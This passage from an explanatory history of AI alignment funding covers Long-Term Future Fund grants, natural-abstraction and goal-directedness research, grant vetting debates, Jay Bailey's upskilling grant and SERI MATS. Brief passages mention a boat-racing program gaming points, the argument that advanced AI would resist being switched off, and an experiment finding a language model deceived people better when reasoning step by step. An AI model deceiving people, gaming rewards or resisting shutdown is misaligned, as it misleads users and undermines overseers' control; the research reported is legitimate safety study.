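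The theorems still apply when their conditions are met only approximately, which partly answers the complaint about infinite limits. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results will nearly always agree unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, knowing one result leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

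The results so far are mathematical and apply to ideal reasoners. The proofs assume that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Natural latents do not always exist, and the proofs do not show that a trained AI system will represent them when they do. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that it will, which is that a system with limited storage should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. They ran no experiments on trained networks. They thanked the LTFF and another donor-supported fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for funding the work.

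The best evidence for convergence has come from other researchers. Wentworth and Lorell cite Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that different modern neural networks largely arrive at similar internal representations. Earlier results were mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features, but in one study, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, solved small algebra problems in different ways. None of these researchers set out to test Wentworth's definitions, so their results support the general idea more than his theory.

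As of 2025 the theory had a small following. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time people work on it. It lists Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, who has developed a related theory of concepts called condensation. One of the theory's three 2023 critics has since said that people discuss it much less than they did then.

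The debate continues, and the LTFF has paid for both sides of it. *Abstractions are not Natural* grew out of conversations during a fellowship that the fund had supported. Another critic disputes the gas example. Physicists have to decide how finely to describe the gas to get from molecules to temperature, and this critic thinks a different observer could reasonably choose differently. If so, even the standard example of a natural concept depends partly on the observer.

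### Shimi on goal-directedness

Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant, from the same round as Wentworth's, paid for a year of work on what it means for a system to have a goal. The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points shows why the question is difficult. It might have been pursuing points, or it might only have learned to turn in circles. One way to find out would be to move the targets and see whether the program went looking for them or kept circling the empty lagoon. Many arguments for the danger of advanced AI, such as the claim that it would resist being switched off, assume that the system pursues goals.

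Researchers used "goal-directed" in several senses, often without noticing. Shimi's literature review sorted out the different intuitions behind the term. Gleave, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's explanation of the grant, called the review an excellent introduction. He thought that universities and companies rewarded people too little for explaining existing research clearly, and that the need for such explanations would grow with the field. Shimi's background helped, since defining goals would require theoretical work much like that in his PhD.

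The next step was to turn the intuitions into a formal definition. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find one that everybody accepted, but he expected the attempts to expose hidden assumptions and lead to a better classification of the kinds of goal-directedness. He also had reservations about Shimi's record, which was still short in alignment. Shimi's earlier papers on distributed computing had only six citations between them, although one had appeared at a leading conference. Gleave was reassured by Hubinger's mentoring, about an hour a week, and by Shimi's plan to look for a permanent job once the pandemic was less of an obstacle.

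Shimi joined Conjecture, a new alignment company in London, in 2022 and moved on to other questions. In that respect the grant worked as Gleave had hoped, as a bridge to an organisation. Gleave's doubt about the definition has held up so far, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus still treats the question of goals as open.

### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes used his year of funding, which came from outside the LTFF, to study what would happen if developers built an AI that learned the way a human brain does. He published his answer in a long series of posts in early 2022.

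Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by genes. It makes pain unpleasant and food and company pleasant, which steers what the larger part learns to want. Copying the learning part without a suitable replacement for the innate part would produce a very capable system with no reason to care about people. Developers would have to write the innate part themselves, which is the boat-racing problem on a far larger scale. Byrnes hopes that understanding how the human brain produces kindness and guilt will show them how to do it.

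Byrnes's theory draws on disputed neuroscience, and some neuroscientists think the cortex has much more structure at birth than he allows. A more practical objection is that the most capable AI systems were built differently. Large language models learn mostly by predicting human-written text, and pick up much of human behaviour that way. Byrnes thinks such systems will fall short and that somebody will eventually build brain-like ones. If he is wrong, much of his work is about a kind of AI that nobody will build. He has also criticised Wentworth's programme, arguing that a theory of abstraction does not address the most important obstacles to alignment.

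After his grant, Byrnes joined the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit in California, which has employed him to continue the same work from Boston.

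## 2021: how funders judged applicants, and the case for funding more of them

Wentworth, Shimi and the other grantees of 2021 applied through a short form. In a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended spending 30 to 60 minutes on it if the applicant had already thought the project through. It later raised this to one to four hours. The fund said further polishing would probably not help. One reader welcomed the advice but warned that applicants would keep polishing because most funders reward it, and suggested publishing a few successful applications that were good enough rather than perfect.

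A short application form saves applicants time but gives reviewers little information. Much of the 2021 debate over funding more independent research concerned how managers could recognise good applicants and what applicants would do to look good.

### From application to renewal

Until 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund took applications in three rounds a year, with about fifty in each. Asya Bergal became chair that February and opened applications all year round. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she considered this a big improvement because the fund could now support people who could not wait for other funders' deadlines. The change was harder on the managers, who generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs and now had to track a separate deadline for every applicant.

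The form asked for a CV and an explanation of how the project would do good. It also had a box allowing the managers to forward the application to other funders. The managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or obviously too weak, about 40 per cent of the total. One manager gave the example of a request to fund a local charity that helps people recycle.

The chair assigned each remaining application to a manager, who read it closely and often interviewed the applicant. The manager might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact references or consult an outside expert. The manager then wrote a short summary for the other managers and scored the application. When the Long-Term Future Fund later described its method, it called this person the principal investigator.

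Scores ran from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average reached about 2.5. One manager with a strong view could therefore decide the outcome. If one of five managers gave 5 and the others gave 2, the average would be 2.6 and the application would succeed. If four gave 4 and the fifth gave −5, the average would be 2.2 and the application would fail.

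Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, considered this method close to ideal, though he wondered whether the threshold should be a little lower. Habryka was less happy with the results because he thought the managers had come under pressure to make safer grants, and that this had greatly reduced the good the fund could expect to do. He called Alex Zhu's departure a great loss in this respect. Zhu had recommended several of the theorists funded in 2019, often with little outside evidence. Vollmer thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good. Another manager reported that about twice as many people complained about the fund taking too many risks as about it taking too few.

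In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, a success rate of 16 per cent. It put the rate at roughly 15 to 30 per cent excluding obvious rejections. Bergal said that when she turned down a serious application, it was usually because the project would not be valuable enough even if it went well. Less often, it was because she lacked evidence that the applicant could carry it out. In some of those cases the applicant had no track record in the area and no referee whose judgement she trusted.

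She was more lenient with people who wanted to move into AI safety from another field. When a reader with a PhD in physics asked how she would assess someone like him, she said she would look at how impressive his work was by the standards of physics, ask his references, and check whether his proposal made sense. She did not expect a record in AI safety. She reasoned that if a trial grant went well, the fund had in some sense paid for a lifetime of good research, so she could justify also funding several people who turned out to be unsuited to the work.

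Renewals were harder to get. The managers were happy to fund people again if they had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option. But the fund took risks on first grants, expecting some to fail, so it had to stop funding those that did. Grantees had to report how they had spent the money, but the managers examined their work in detail only if they applied again, because doing so for every small grant would have taken more time than it was worth. The managers sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, but they made no systematic forecasts. When Habryka tried forecasting at LessWrong, he needed at least five to ten hours to write a useful set of forecasts.

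A commenter observed that the fund had renewed few grants to individuals, and worried that people would return to universities and established organisations when the money ran out. Habryka shared this worry and did not think the fund had found a good solution.

### Three ways to convince a manager

Wentworth's guide to independent research from late 2021, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, passes on a rough model of the fund's decisions that he had from Habryka. Successful applicants for alignment research usually did at least one of three things:

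- They wrote an application showing that they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy for working on it.
- They had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted.
- They had published something, typically on LessWrong, that showed the same understanding.

References most clearly favour people with contacts. Möhn blamed his own rejections on his lack of contacts. The managers gave less weight to a glowing letter from an unknown professor than to a sentence from a MIRI researcher, because they knew how to interpret the researcher's comments.

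Habryka considered clear applications rare, though they look like the fairest route to a grant. He wished applicants would "pretend they're writing me an email explaining what they plan to do". This is easy for applicants who have talked to Habryka or people like him, but those who have only written academic proposals are more likely to address the general public and exaggerate the benefits of their research. Wentworth had learned to write that way as an undergraduate, and expected the managers to react badly to it.

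Wentworth thought most newcomers would have to rely on published writing. Anyone could post on LessWrong, and managers could judge the posts for themselves. But new writers had to do this work unpaid, and experienced researchers ignored most posts that did not look promising. Wentworth advised newcomers to message researchers to ask for comments, which made an answer much more likely. He expected regular writing to lead to personal contacts eventually, though more slowly for people who lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area, away from the managers.

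A former fund manager, commenting on Bergal's *Reflections*, wrote that managers had little time or training, so they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, and known applicants were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found people within effective altruism and the LessWrong community but often missed promising candidates outside them. The commenter recommended hiring managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was wary of this because she had seen weaker evaluators sometimes reject excellent applications or overlook serious problems. She often could not tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she reread the whole application herself.

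### What a grant paid

Pay rose between 2019 and 2021, though the fund had no salary scale. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 grant from 2019 had to last about a year and a half, or $20,000 a year. In 2021 Shimi got $60,000 for one year, and Wentworth got $35,000 for work he expected to take six months. Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and thought that many postgraduates and adjunct professors could earn more from alignment grants than they did at their universities.

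Grants were not directly comparable to salaries. The fund's staff told one grantee, then living in Brazil, that many recipients paid tax on their grants. He consulted a tax lawyer and found that his grant was exempt. He suspected that others who were new to grants were paying tax unnecessarily. Self-employed people in the United States had to buy their own health insurance.

Some applicants asked for too little. Bergal thought that many altruistic people, including herself, were irrationally frugal, and felt awkward asking for a better desk or an assistant. Adam Gleave suggested a way to decide how much to pay people who already had a badly paid job doing valuable work. If he would happily pay someone $80,000 a year to do the work independently and their employer paid $50,000, the fund should be willing to pay the missing $30,000. (The figures are an illustration; he stated the rule in general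 terms.)

A guest fund manager later said that, as a rule of thumb, the fund offered people trying out alignment research a grant of about six months at 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. The discount was meant to keep out people who only wanted the money. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70 per cent, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get 100 per cent or more. Managers also considered the cost of living, whether the applicant had a family, and the quality of the research. At 70 per cent, Wentworth's $90,000 would correspond to an industry salary of about $129,000.

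### Steiner on the shortage of vetting

By 2021, people in the field were saying that donors had more money for AI safety than they could find good uses for. But the fund was still looking for donations to cover the $3 million to $8 million it expected to spend that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. In *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021), Charlie Steiner, then staying at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, asked why the money was not producing more research. He thought there were enough talented people, but too few places to train them, too few organisations to employ them, and too little capacity to vet them.

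Steiner argued that a funder that pays everyone who asks will get a flood of pointless requests, so it checks credentials, reads earlier work and asks experts. These checks take time and encourage managers to pick safe candidates. He called credentials, past work and reputation "cred". Someone without cred may have a good plan and be able to prove it, but the proof takes so long to examine that the funder says no.

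This limits how fast a field can grow. Existing organisations can hire only as many beginners as they can supervise. New organisations need founders with credibility, which people usually gain by working at an existing organisation first. If existing organisations put off hiring until they urgently need people, they will have too few experienced staff to train the new hires.

Steiner called the usual checks, such as a one-hour interview, weak vetting. In strong vetting, a manager might talk to an applicant at length every day for a week, or spend four days studying a proposal and come back with suggestions. Afterwards, a trusted person would check on the project every week and step in if it went wrong. This would let managers fund good people with no reputation, but Steiner saw that they could also use this power to protect existing interests.

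The fund was far from being able to do strong vetting. Spending four days on each of the 211 applications of 2020 would have taken 844 working days, well over three years for one full-time person. The fund's five managers could each offer 3 to 10 hours a week, or 15 to 50 hours in total. Even if they had discarded 40 per cent of the applications, vetting the rest would have taken one full-time person about two years.

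A funder that supervised projects every week would also be hard to distinguish from a research organisation. Steiner thought research organisations were already better at judging individuals than funders were at judging organisations, so hard-to-assess work might often do better inside an organisation than on its own grant. This is an argument against funding more independent researchers, though Steiner did not press it.

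He suggested that lowering standards for small grants might be cheaper than strong vetting. A funder can make many risky grants if they fail for unrelated reasons, just as an investor can hold many risky shares if they do not all fall together. The idea depends on how well weak vetting keeps out frauds, which he did not know. He recommended that people without established credibility who wanted to start something choose projects that anyone could check, such as the EA Hotel. A few photographs were enough to prove that the hotel existed and was full of people working on effective altruism projects.

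### Whether more money would make the research worse

Wentworth replied that Steiner's remedies were hard to apply in a preparadigmatic field. He said nobody knew what a textbook or training programme should contain, and organisations did not understand the work well enough to divide it among more people. Steiner agreed that there was no complete plan, but thought there was useful work to hand out. He had questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he had no time to investigate, and estimated that he could supervise about one person on them.

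Another commenter suggested that a field without a paradigm should pay many people to explore different directions. The commenter thought these people would not need a textbook or a senior supervisor, and that a standard curriculum might narrow the range of ideas they explored. They could later test their ideas in a tournament, with one player defending a proposal, another attacking it and a third judging.

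Wentworth agreed that this made sense on a small scale and probably at the current level of spending, but he objected to putting a lot of money into it. He argued that large sums change what people do, because people adapt to whatever earns money, and that alignment funders had no reliable standard of good research. Applicants would therefore get better at looking good to funders, whether or not their research improved. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it.

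A commenter accepted that applicants adapt to funders but argued that scarce money makes them do it more. If everyone who applies starts out idealistic, each rejection makes them a little more cynical and more inclined to propose whatever funders seem to want. On this view, more money would mean fewer rejections and therefore less pretence. If the United Nations gave everyone a basic income, people would work on whatever seemed best to them.

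This is persuasive for a fixed group of applicants, but more money also attracts more applicants. Bergal's figures allow a rough check. In 2020 the fund turned down 177 of 211 applications, or 84 per cent. Between March 2022 and March 2023, when it had much more to give, it turned down 615 of 878, or 70 per cent. Each applicant had a better chance, consistent with the reply, but the number of rejections more than tripled. If each rejection adds to cynicism, as the commenter proposed, total cynicism would have risen. Nobody measured whether applicants changed their plans to please the fund, so the matter cannot be settled from these figures.

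The basic income example avoids the problem by removing selection, but hardly any of that money would go to alignment. A fund with a couple of million dollars a year has to select among applicants, and they will try to guess its criteria.

Wentworth's second premise is better supported. Managers often disagreed about what was valuable, and forum votes and endorsements were poor substitutes for a standard. But in a reply to a reader of his guide, Wentworth recounted a conversation with Evan Hubinger, who did evaluate applications. The two had very different views of alignment and would have ranked applications differently, but they expected to agree on most of those good enough to fund. Either would back a project that looked valuable on some plausible view, even one he thought was probably wrong, so an applicant did not have to guess one manager's favourite theory. This works as long as there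 is enough money for every plausible project. When money is short, managers have to rank projects and their own theories matter more, so scarcity does make the incentives worse in this respect.

An account by another commenter, an independent researcher with a year or two of funding, also supports the reply. He wrote that everyone said they wanted textbooks, courses and clear summaries, but he had never seen such work win anyone a grant or a job over research. He gave up larger projects of this kind, even when he thought they might be the most important things he could do, because they would leave him with less research to show. He thought a first grant was quite easy to get, but he worried about having to get another every year, perhaps for ten years. He had changed his work to suit funders, as Wentworth feared, but he did so because his funding was short-term.

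One participant wanted the fund to give away more money with much less vetting, rejecting only scams and work that was not really about safety. They argued that great work would become known and mediocre work would be forgotten. Another doubted this because the field had no reliable way to tell the two apart, and people looking for funding had good reason to seek votes and praise from well-known researchers. The first replied that most bad grants were harmless, so it was better to make some than to miss good ones.

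They also discussed fraud. One commenter thought that requiring people to take a pay cut would be enough to select for idealists, which is the reasoning behind the later 70 per cent rule. A pay cut can put off someone who is only after money, but it doesn't show whether a sincere applicant is good at research.

### Wentworth's case for independence

Wentworth wanted more independent researchers because he thought a preparadigmatic field needed people with no commitment to existing agendas. Some fund managers favoured independence because they thought bad incentives in academic and industry laboratories could leave researchers there less productive than independent ones, though Gleave disagreed.

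Wentworth's guide compares the field with optics before Newton, as Thomas Kuhn described it. Writers on optics had no shared beliefs to build on, so each had to start from the foundations. They could choose their own experiments, but had to spend much of their time arguing with rival schools. Wentworth expected that alignment researchers would likewise have to explain why they had chosen a problem, why their methods might work and what success would look like, often before they had any results. He told them to put examples at the start, since even technical readers skip dense mathematics.

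Wentworth wanted newcomers applying for grants to ask themselves what the most important problems in alignment were and how they were going to solve them. He took this test from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. Hamming used to sit with the chemists at lunch and ask them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of those problems they were working on, and then why they were working on anything else. After that, the chemists no longer welcomed him at their table.

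He thought newcomers' most common mistake was having no idea what was holding the field back or how their project would help. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer Hamming's questions clearly got funding. He was not a fund manager, and warned that his advice was speculative. If he was right, most of the applicants the fund turned down could not answer the questions clearly. But a good researcher who explains things badly could fail too.

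Wentworth did not claim that everyone had to pass the test. Byrnes commented that when he took up alignment in 2019 he had been "aiming for minor contributions", such as helpful comments on other people's posts. He thought the test was reasonable for someone asking to be paid full time, but not for someone just starting to learn about the field.

The guide also advises newcomers to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, which Wentworth called using one's Pareto frontier. A person may be neither the best biologist nor the best economist in the field, but if nobody else is better at both, the combination may lead to something new. He quoted Shimi's observation that people looking for an untried direction usually choose the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. Wentworth thought that ideas based only on programming, some machine learning and popular blogs had probably occurred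 to someone already.

A reader asked what people without any unusual knowledge should do, noting that few alignment researchers knew much geology but that economics still seemed more useful to study. Wentworth answered that people who studied whatever their own view of the problem required would end up knowing different things anyway. He added that anyone who found themselves studying only machine learning should branch out.

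This advice favours people who have had time to build broad knowledge, and he wanted the field to recruit more of them. It had mostly drawn undergraduates, who had no career to abandon and would work for little money. By late 2021 he thought there was enough money to attract older people. He told them that the work involved almost no academic bureaucracy and that he usually heard back about his applications in about a month.

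### Objections to the guide

The commenter who thought that people work more slowly without a supervisor also worried about how to measure progress. Researchers who spent too long on agendas and concepts might get little done, and one well-known scientist from another field avoided alignment because he could not tell what counted as progress. The commenter wanted researchers to work on concrete technical problems until alignment became an ordinary academic subject, with results that others could check and build on.

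Wentworth's project fits this worry, since nobody had run its main test nearly two years after he announced it. But academic reviewers can only measure progress on questions they recognise, and they rarely accepted the more conceptual alignment papers. A researcher who chose questions because progress on them was easy to measure might make steady progress on the wrong ones. The worry is stronger for people who want to run experiments than for people who, like Wentworth, are trying to work out which experiments would matter.

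Academia had practical limits too. A researcher from a university safety laboratory, commenting on Steiner's post, said that his group had no large computing cluster or research engineers, and that some of its safety projects had been waiting for over a year. A PhD was also an awkward way to get the broad training that Wentworth recommended, and he joked that dropping out of one was among the field's most widely recognised credentials. One reader, in the seventh year of a PhD, said that only the first year or two are broad, and regretted working on a thesis that was unlikely to help with alignment.

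Other readers raised the financial risk. One said he had once longed for the life he imagined independent researchers had, and thought the guide's enthusiastic tone could lead people like him to give up a career they could not easily resume, or to start with too little money to fall back on. Each researcher risks their only career, whereas a fund that makes 34 grants can tolerate many failures. Someone who spends a year learning the field and another year on a project may find it hard to return to their old profession, as the independent researcher with the short grant pointed out.

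Gleave thought grants partly offset this risk by letting people produce work they can show to cautious employers. But this helps only people whose work is good, and only if employers can tell that it is.

The reader who had just given notice at work, and had enough money for about three years, asked Wentworth how he could find out quickly whether he was suited to research. He was considering an eight-week trial, but Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks was more realistic. Wentworth also advised him to write up how he had reached his ideas, which would do more than his results to prevent a mistaken rejection. Another independent researcher, aged 50, suggested a quicker test, which was to skim several research agendas and decide which looked most promising. If they all looked the same to him, he was probably not suited to working independently, because he would have to rely on his own judgement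 every day.

The same researcher warned newcomers not to tie their self-worth to LessWrong. Its users presented it as open to every new idea, but it was also a meeting place for people who liked particular problems and styles of research, so good work of another kind might get no response. That could hurt a researcher's pride, and if they needed the site to attract a funder's attention, it could also keep them from getting a grant.

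### Adverse selection

New funders had a further reason to be careful. A project that looks promising may lack money because other funders have already examined and rejected it. This is adverse selection, in which the projects left for a newcomer tend to be worse than average. Suppose that half of 200 projects are good, and that a competent fund accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The fund rejects 20 good projects and 80 bad ones, so a donor who picks at random from the rejected projects has a one in five chance of finding a good one.

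Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described cases he had seen as an LTFF manager, with details altered to protect the applicants. In one, an academic asked for money for safety research in a field that none of the managers knew. Linch found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the approach was common there, although the application claimed it was new. A private donor without such contacts might have funded it. Some donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, only more slowly. The manager found that in several cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

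The fund rarely published its reasons for rejecting applications. Linch thought that publishing them would often be unfair to applicants and would discourage others from applying, and that the reasons might rest on confidential information. Publishing them could also lead other funders to copy a highly subjective judgement. So a donor usually could not tell whether earlier funders had found a serious problem, had rejected the project for a bad reason or had never seen it. Usually, the managers simply did not expect a rejected project to do enough good to justify its cost, sometimes because the applicant had already received a grant and produced mediocre results.

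He also included a case in which he had been too cautious. He began investigating a few worrying things in an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already paid the applicant without, as far as he could tell, making the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. Byrnes got his first year of funding elsewhere after the LTFF had turned him down, which is another reason for donors not to treat a rejection as final.

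How much this should worry a donor depends on how much harm the worst projects do. Austin, who helped run the fundraising site Manifund, compared the field to investing in start-ups, where one huge success makes up for 99 failures. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of good. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding them all does 1,000 units of harm, so careful selection is essential. Austin believed the first case was more realistic, and that the best projects often look unpromising at first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, stressed that projects could do real harm, for example if a funder paid someone combative to speak to the public on the field's behalf.

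Scott Alexander, a blogger who also gave grants, asked why funders did not share their doubts in a private chat. Linch said that they already did so to some extent and were working on a better system. A commenter called Yellow objected that applicants could not answer criticism that circulated only among funders, and that most of Linch's examples should be handled either by a public statement or by letting each funder decide independently. Linch replied that funders should usually judge the quality of published research for themselves. He wanted them to share information that was hard for others to find, such as evidence of dishonesty or an expert's opinion that a supposedly new approach was standard.

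## 2022: more money, and programmes that supplied mentors

In 2022 people who wanted to work on alignment could apply to more funders, and new cohort programmes began to offer them mentors. The largest new funder was the FTX Future Fund, which opened at the end of February. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who had run the LTFF alone until 2018, led the fund.

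Besides taking applications, the Future Fund gave budgets to dozens of regrantors, who looked for promising people and projects and recommended grants to them. Regranting was one answer to the shortage of vetting that Steiner had described, because a regrantor who had worked with someone for a year already knew what a fund manager would need days to find out. But it made contacts matter even more, since a regrantor in Berkeley was unlikely to know anyone in Kagoshima.

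The LTFF also grew, on a smaller scale. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund had made 34 grants in all of 2020. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022. The fund accepted 37 per cent of applications over the sixteen months, a higher rate than in Bergal's figures for the year to March 2023, so the rate depends on the period and perhaps on the counting method. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022.

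### Who received the LTFF's money

The published list has 261 entries, fewer than the 327 grants, so any count from it is a minimum. The table compares the entries dated 2022 with the three rounds of 2019. It counts people by the same rule as the earlier table, but also includes small teams and people listed as anonymous.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 49 | 186 |
| Total | $1.76 million | $7.6 million |
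| Individual alignment grants | 13 | about 90 |
| Sum of these | $326,000 | about $3.3 million |
| Share of the total | 19 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Average | $25,000 | $36,000 |

The number of individual alignment grants grew sevenfold and the total money tenfold. The average grant grew by less than half, so most of the extra money funded more people. The grant entries are one line long and sometimes vague, so a stricter reader might exclude about ten.

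Grant sizes also varied far more than in 2019, when every individual alignment grant was between $10,000 and $43,000. In 2022, sixteen were for less than $5,000, often for a computer or a course, and seven were for $100,000 or more. Wentworth received $180,000 for a year's work on applications of natural abstraction, six times his first grant. About 25 of the grants mention study, upskilling or a change of career, compared with only three that clearly did in 2019.

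A reader whose organisation treated patients in rural Uganda thanked the managers for explaining their grants in ordinary language. But he struggled to see why one person should get $100,000 for six months of work on AI safety when his organisation could treat more than 50,000 patients for that money. Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds, had argued in the report that many grantees could easily find jobs in technology or finance, and that some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Grantees also had no health insurance or office, and little security. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to make up for this. These are reasons why the fund had to pay so much to attract grantees, but they don't show that the research was worth the money, which is what the reader doubted.

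### Jay Bailey's upskilling grant

Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, Australia, received one of the larger upskilling grants, $79,120, in June 2022. He published an account of his first five months because at least three people had asked him about the grant. His background was closer to Möhn's than to Byrnes's. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science from a university ranked around 1,000th and had worked as a programmer for three and a half years, including eighteen months at Amazon. His only training in machine learning was half an online course.

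Bailey spent longer on the application than the fund recommended, mostly on polishing that he later thought unnecessary. He also spent days deciding how much money to ask for. He gave the managers three figures, set at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of his contractor earnings, and told them he did not expect the highest and might not accept the lowest. They paid him the middle one, close to their rule of thumb of 70 per cent, and added money for tutors and computing. AI Safety Support handled those expenses, which made them tax-free. Bailey then published his full application, including the sums, to spare other people the same worry.

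He had assumed he would need a full course in linear algebra before he could use machine learning software. AI Safety Support helped him plan, and people at laboratories where he hoped to work commented on the plan. They persuaded him to drop many of the prerequisites and learn the mathematics alongside the programming. He also hired tutors for mathematics, reinforcement learning and a demanding course in machine learning engineering. He thought the tutors sped him up considerably and cost little compared with his own pay.

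Bailey had intended to do 25 hours of concentrated work a week. He managed about 20, with some weeks as low as 15 and others as high as 30. In five months he:

- learned linear algebra and basic probability well, and calculus, by his own account, poorly
- joined a group to study an introductory course on alignment
- reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and wrote an explanation of one that a training course later used
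- finished about three quarters of the engineering course
- built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch

He had planned to go deeper into reinforcement learning, but after a couple of months he could see that the field was moving towards language models. He had left part of his plan open, so he switched to transformers. He believed that without the switch he would probably not have won a place at MATS, then called SERI MATS, in Berkeley.

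Looking back, Möhn at first wished he had spent two years on the basics before trying to produce results. Bailey did something similar in a few months, with two advantages over Möhn. Bailey's grant paid him only to learn, so he didn't have to deliver results by the end of it. He also had other people criticise his plan before he started, which saved him from at least one long detour.

His sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, is less cheerful. He had made getting into SERI MATS his goal, when he should have aimed to do good research in a particular area, and had applied to almost any mentor who might take him. Owain Evans and Beth Barnes accepted him. Evans's projects were not ready when the participants arrived, so Bailey and a colleague spent a day or two testing whether a language model deceived people better if it reasoned step by step, and found that it did. Evans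 asked them not to publish the result in case it helped others make models more capable. Bailey disagreed but complied, and afterwards took less initiative. He also spent time on mathematics that would have been better spent on engineering, and got little done.

Bailey then took up interpretability and applied to SERI MATS again. During the two-week trial, his teammate did most of the work and suggested they finish separately, and Bailey gave up. By then he had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project with Joseph Bloom, another grantee. After some difficulty they found an arrangement that worked, in which Bloom did the analysis and Bailey did the programming that Bloom would otherwise have had to do later. At the end of 2023 Bailey got a job with the British government's AI safety task force, testing what AI models can do.

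The upskilling grant led to a job in the field after about eighteen months and several mistakes. The account doesn't show how often this happened. When a reader asked what share of upskilling grantees went on to do useful work, a staff member replied that the fund had no public figures. Informal checks looked encouraging, and the staff were preparing a proper evaluation.

### SERI MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial of its ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS) in the winter of 2021–22. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor, and his weekly calls with 14 participants seem to have been part of the trial. In the last phase, each participant chose an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it.

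The summer programme of 2022 was much bigger. The organisers explained its design in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. Applicants answered questions that each mentor had written, and the mentors chose whom to take. Participants then went through three stages:

1. For four weeks they studied a research agenda online for about ten hours a week.
2. For two weeks they tried out a project with their mentor.
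3. If that went well, they spent eight weeks in Berkeley working on research, with free housing and a shared office.

Participants received $6,000 after the trial project and another $16,000 at the end. The mentors included Barnes, Hubinger and Wentworth. Wentworth had become a mentor less than three years after his first LTFF grant. The winter programme that followed listed 17 mentors, including Alex Turner, another early grantee.

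The LTFF paid $316,000 towards the summer programme in June 2022, but it was not the main funder. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the same cohort, and Open Philanthropy had earlier given the programme $195,000.

The organisers believed that many capable people stayed out of alignment because they lacked contacts, peers, secure income or the nerve to take a risk. The stipend and housing dealt with money and isolation, and the mentors provided the supervision that Möhn and others had gone without. Mentors' time was still scarce, so the organisers preferred turning away a strong applicant to burdening a mentor with a weak one, and they let mentors leave at any time.

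MATS also gave participants references, a benefit its organisers did not emphasise. In March 2023 the LTFF paid $167,480 to four participants who wanted to continue their project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who assessed them, worried that none had an established research record, and he did not expect their method to solve the underlying problem. But strong recommendations from Wentworth and Colin Burns, whose work they were building on, made him much more enthusiastic. An unknown beginner could now earn in a few months the kind of endorsement that had decided many 2019 grants.

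In exchange, participants gave up some freedom to choose their own questions. The organisers preferred newcomers to work on a mentor's agenda for the first few months, because they thought newcomers would learn fastest this way and could be useful to the mentor as assistants. Evans's decision about Bailey's experiment shows that a mentor could also control what participants published. But supervision was fairly light. According to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, each participant in the later programme spent one or two hours a week with a mentor. They chose a research direction together, and the participant was expected to develop an independent one over time.

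Parikh thought that MATS was vital to the supply of new researchers. It had many more qualified applicants than places, and nearly all participants spoke well of it. He was puzzled that organisations did not run larger internships themselves. He noted that a host organisation may offer an intern a job, but MATS had no jobs to give, so many participants went on to LTFF grants for independent projects. The fund's list up to April 2023 has seven such grants to former participants, worth $461,480 in total. Larsen, who gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 in early 2023, had encouraged him to apply to organisations as well, because he thought people were generally more productive there. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom was likely not to get one, and in that case Larsen was happy to fund him to work independently.

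The programme therefore trained people for independent research but did not replace it. Its graduates started with a project, a network and a referee, but they still had to work out their next steps themselves.

### The worry about inherited agendas, and Refine

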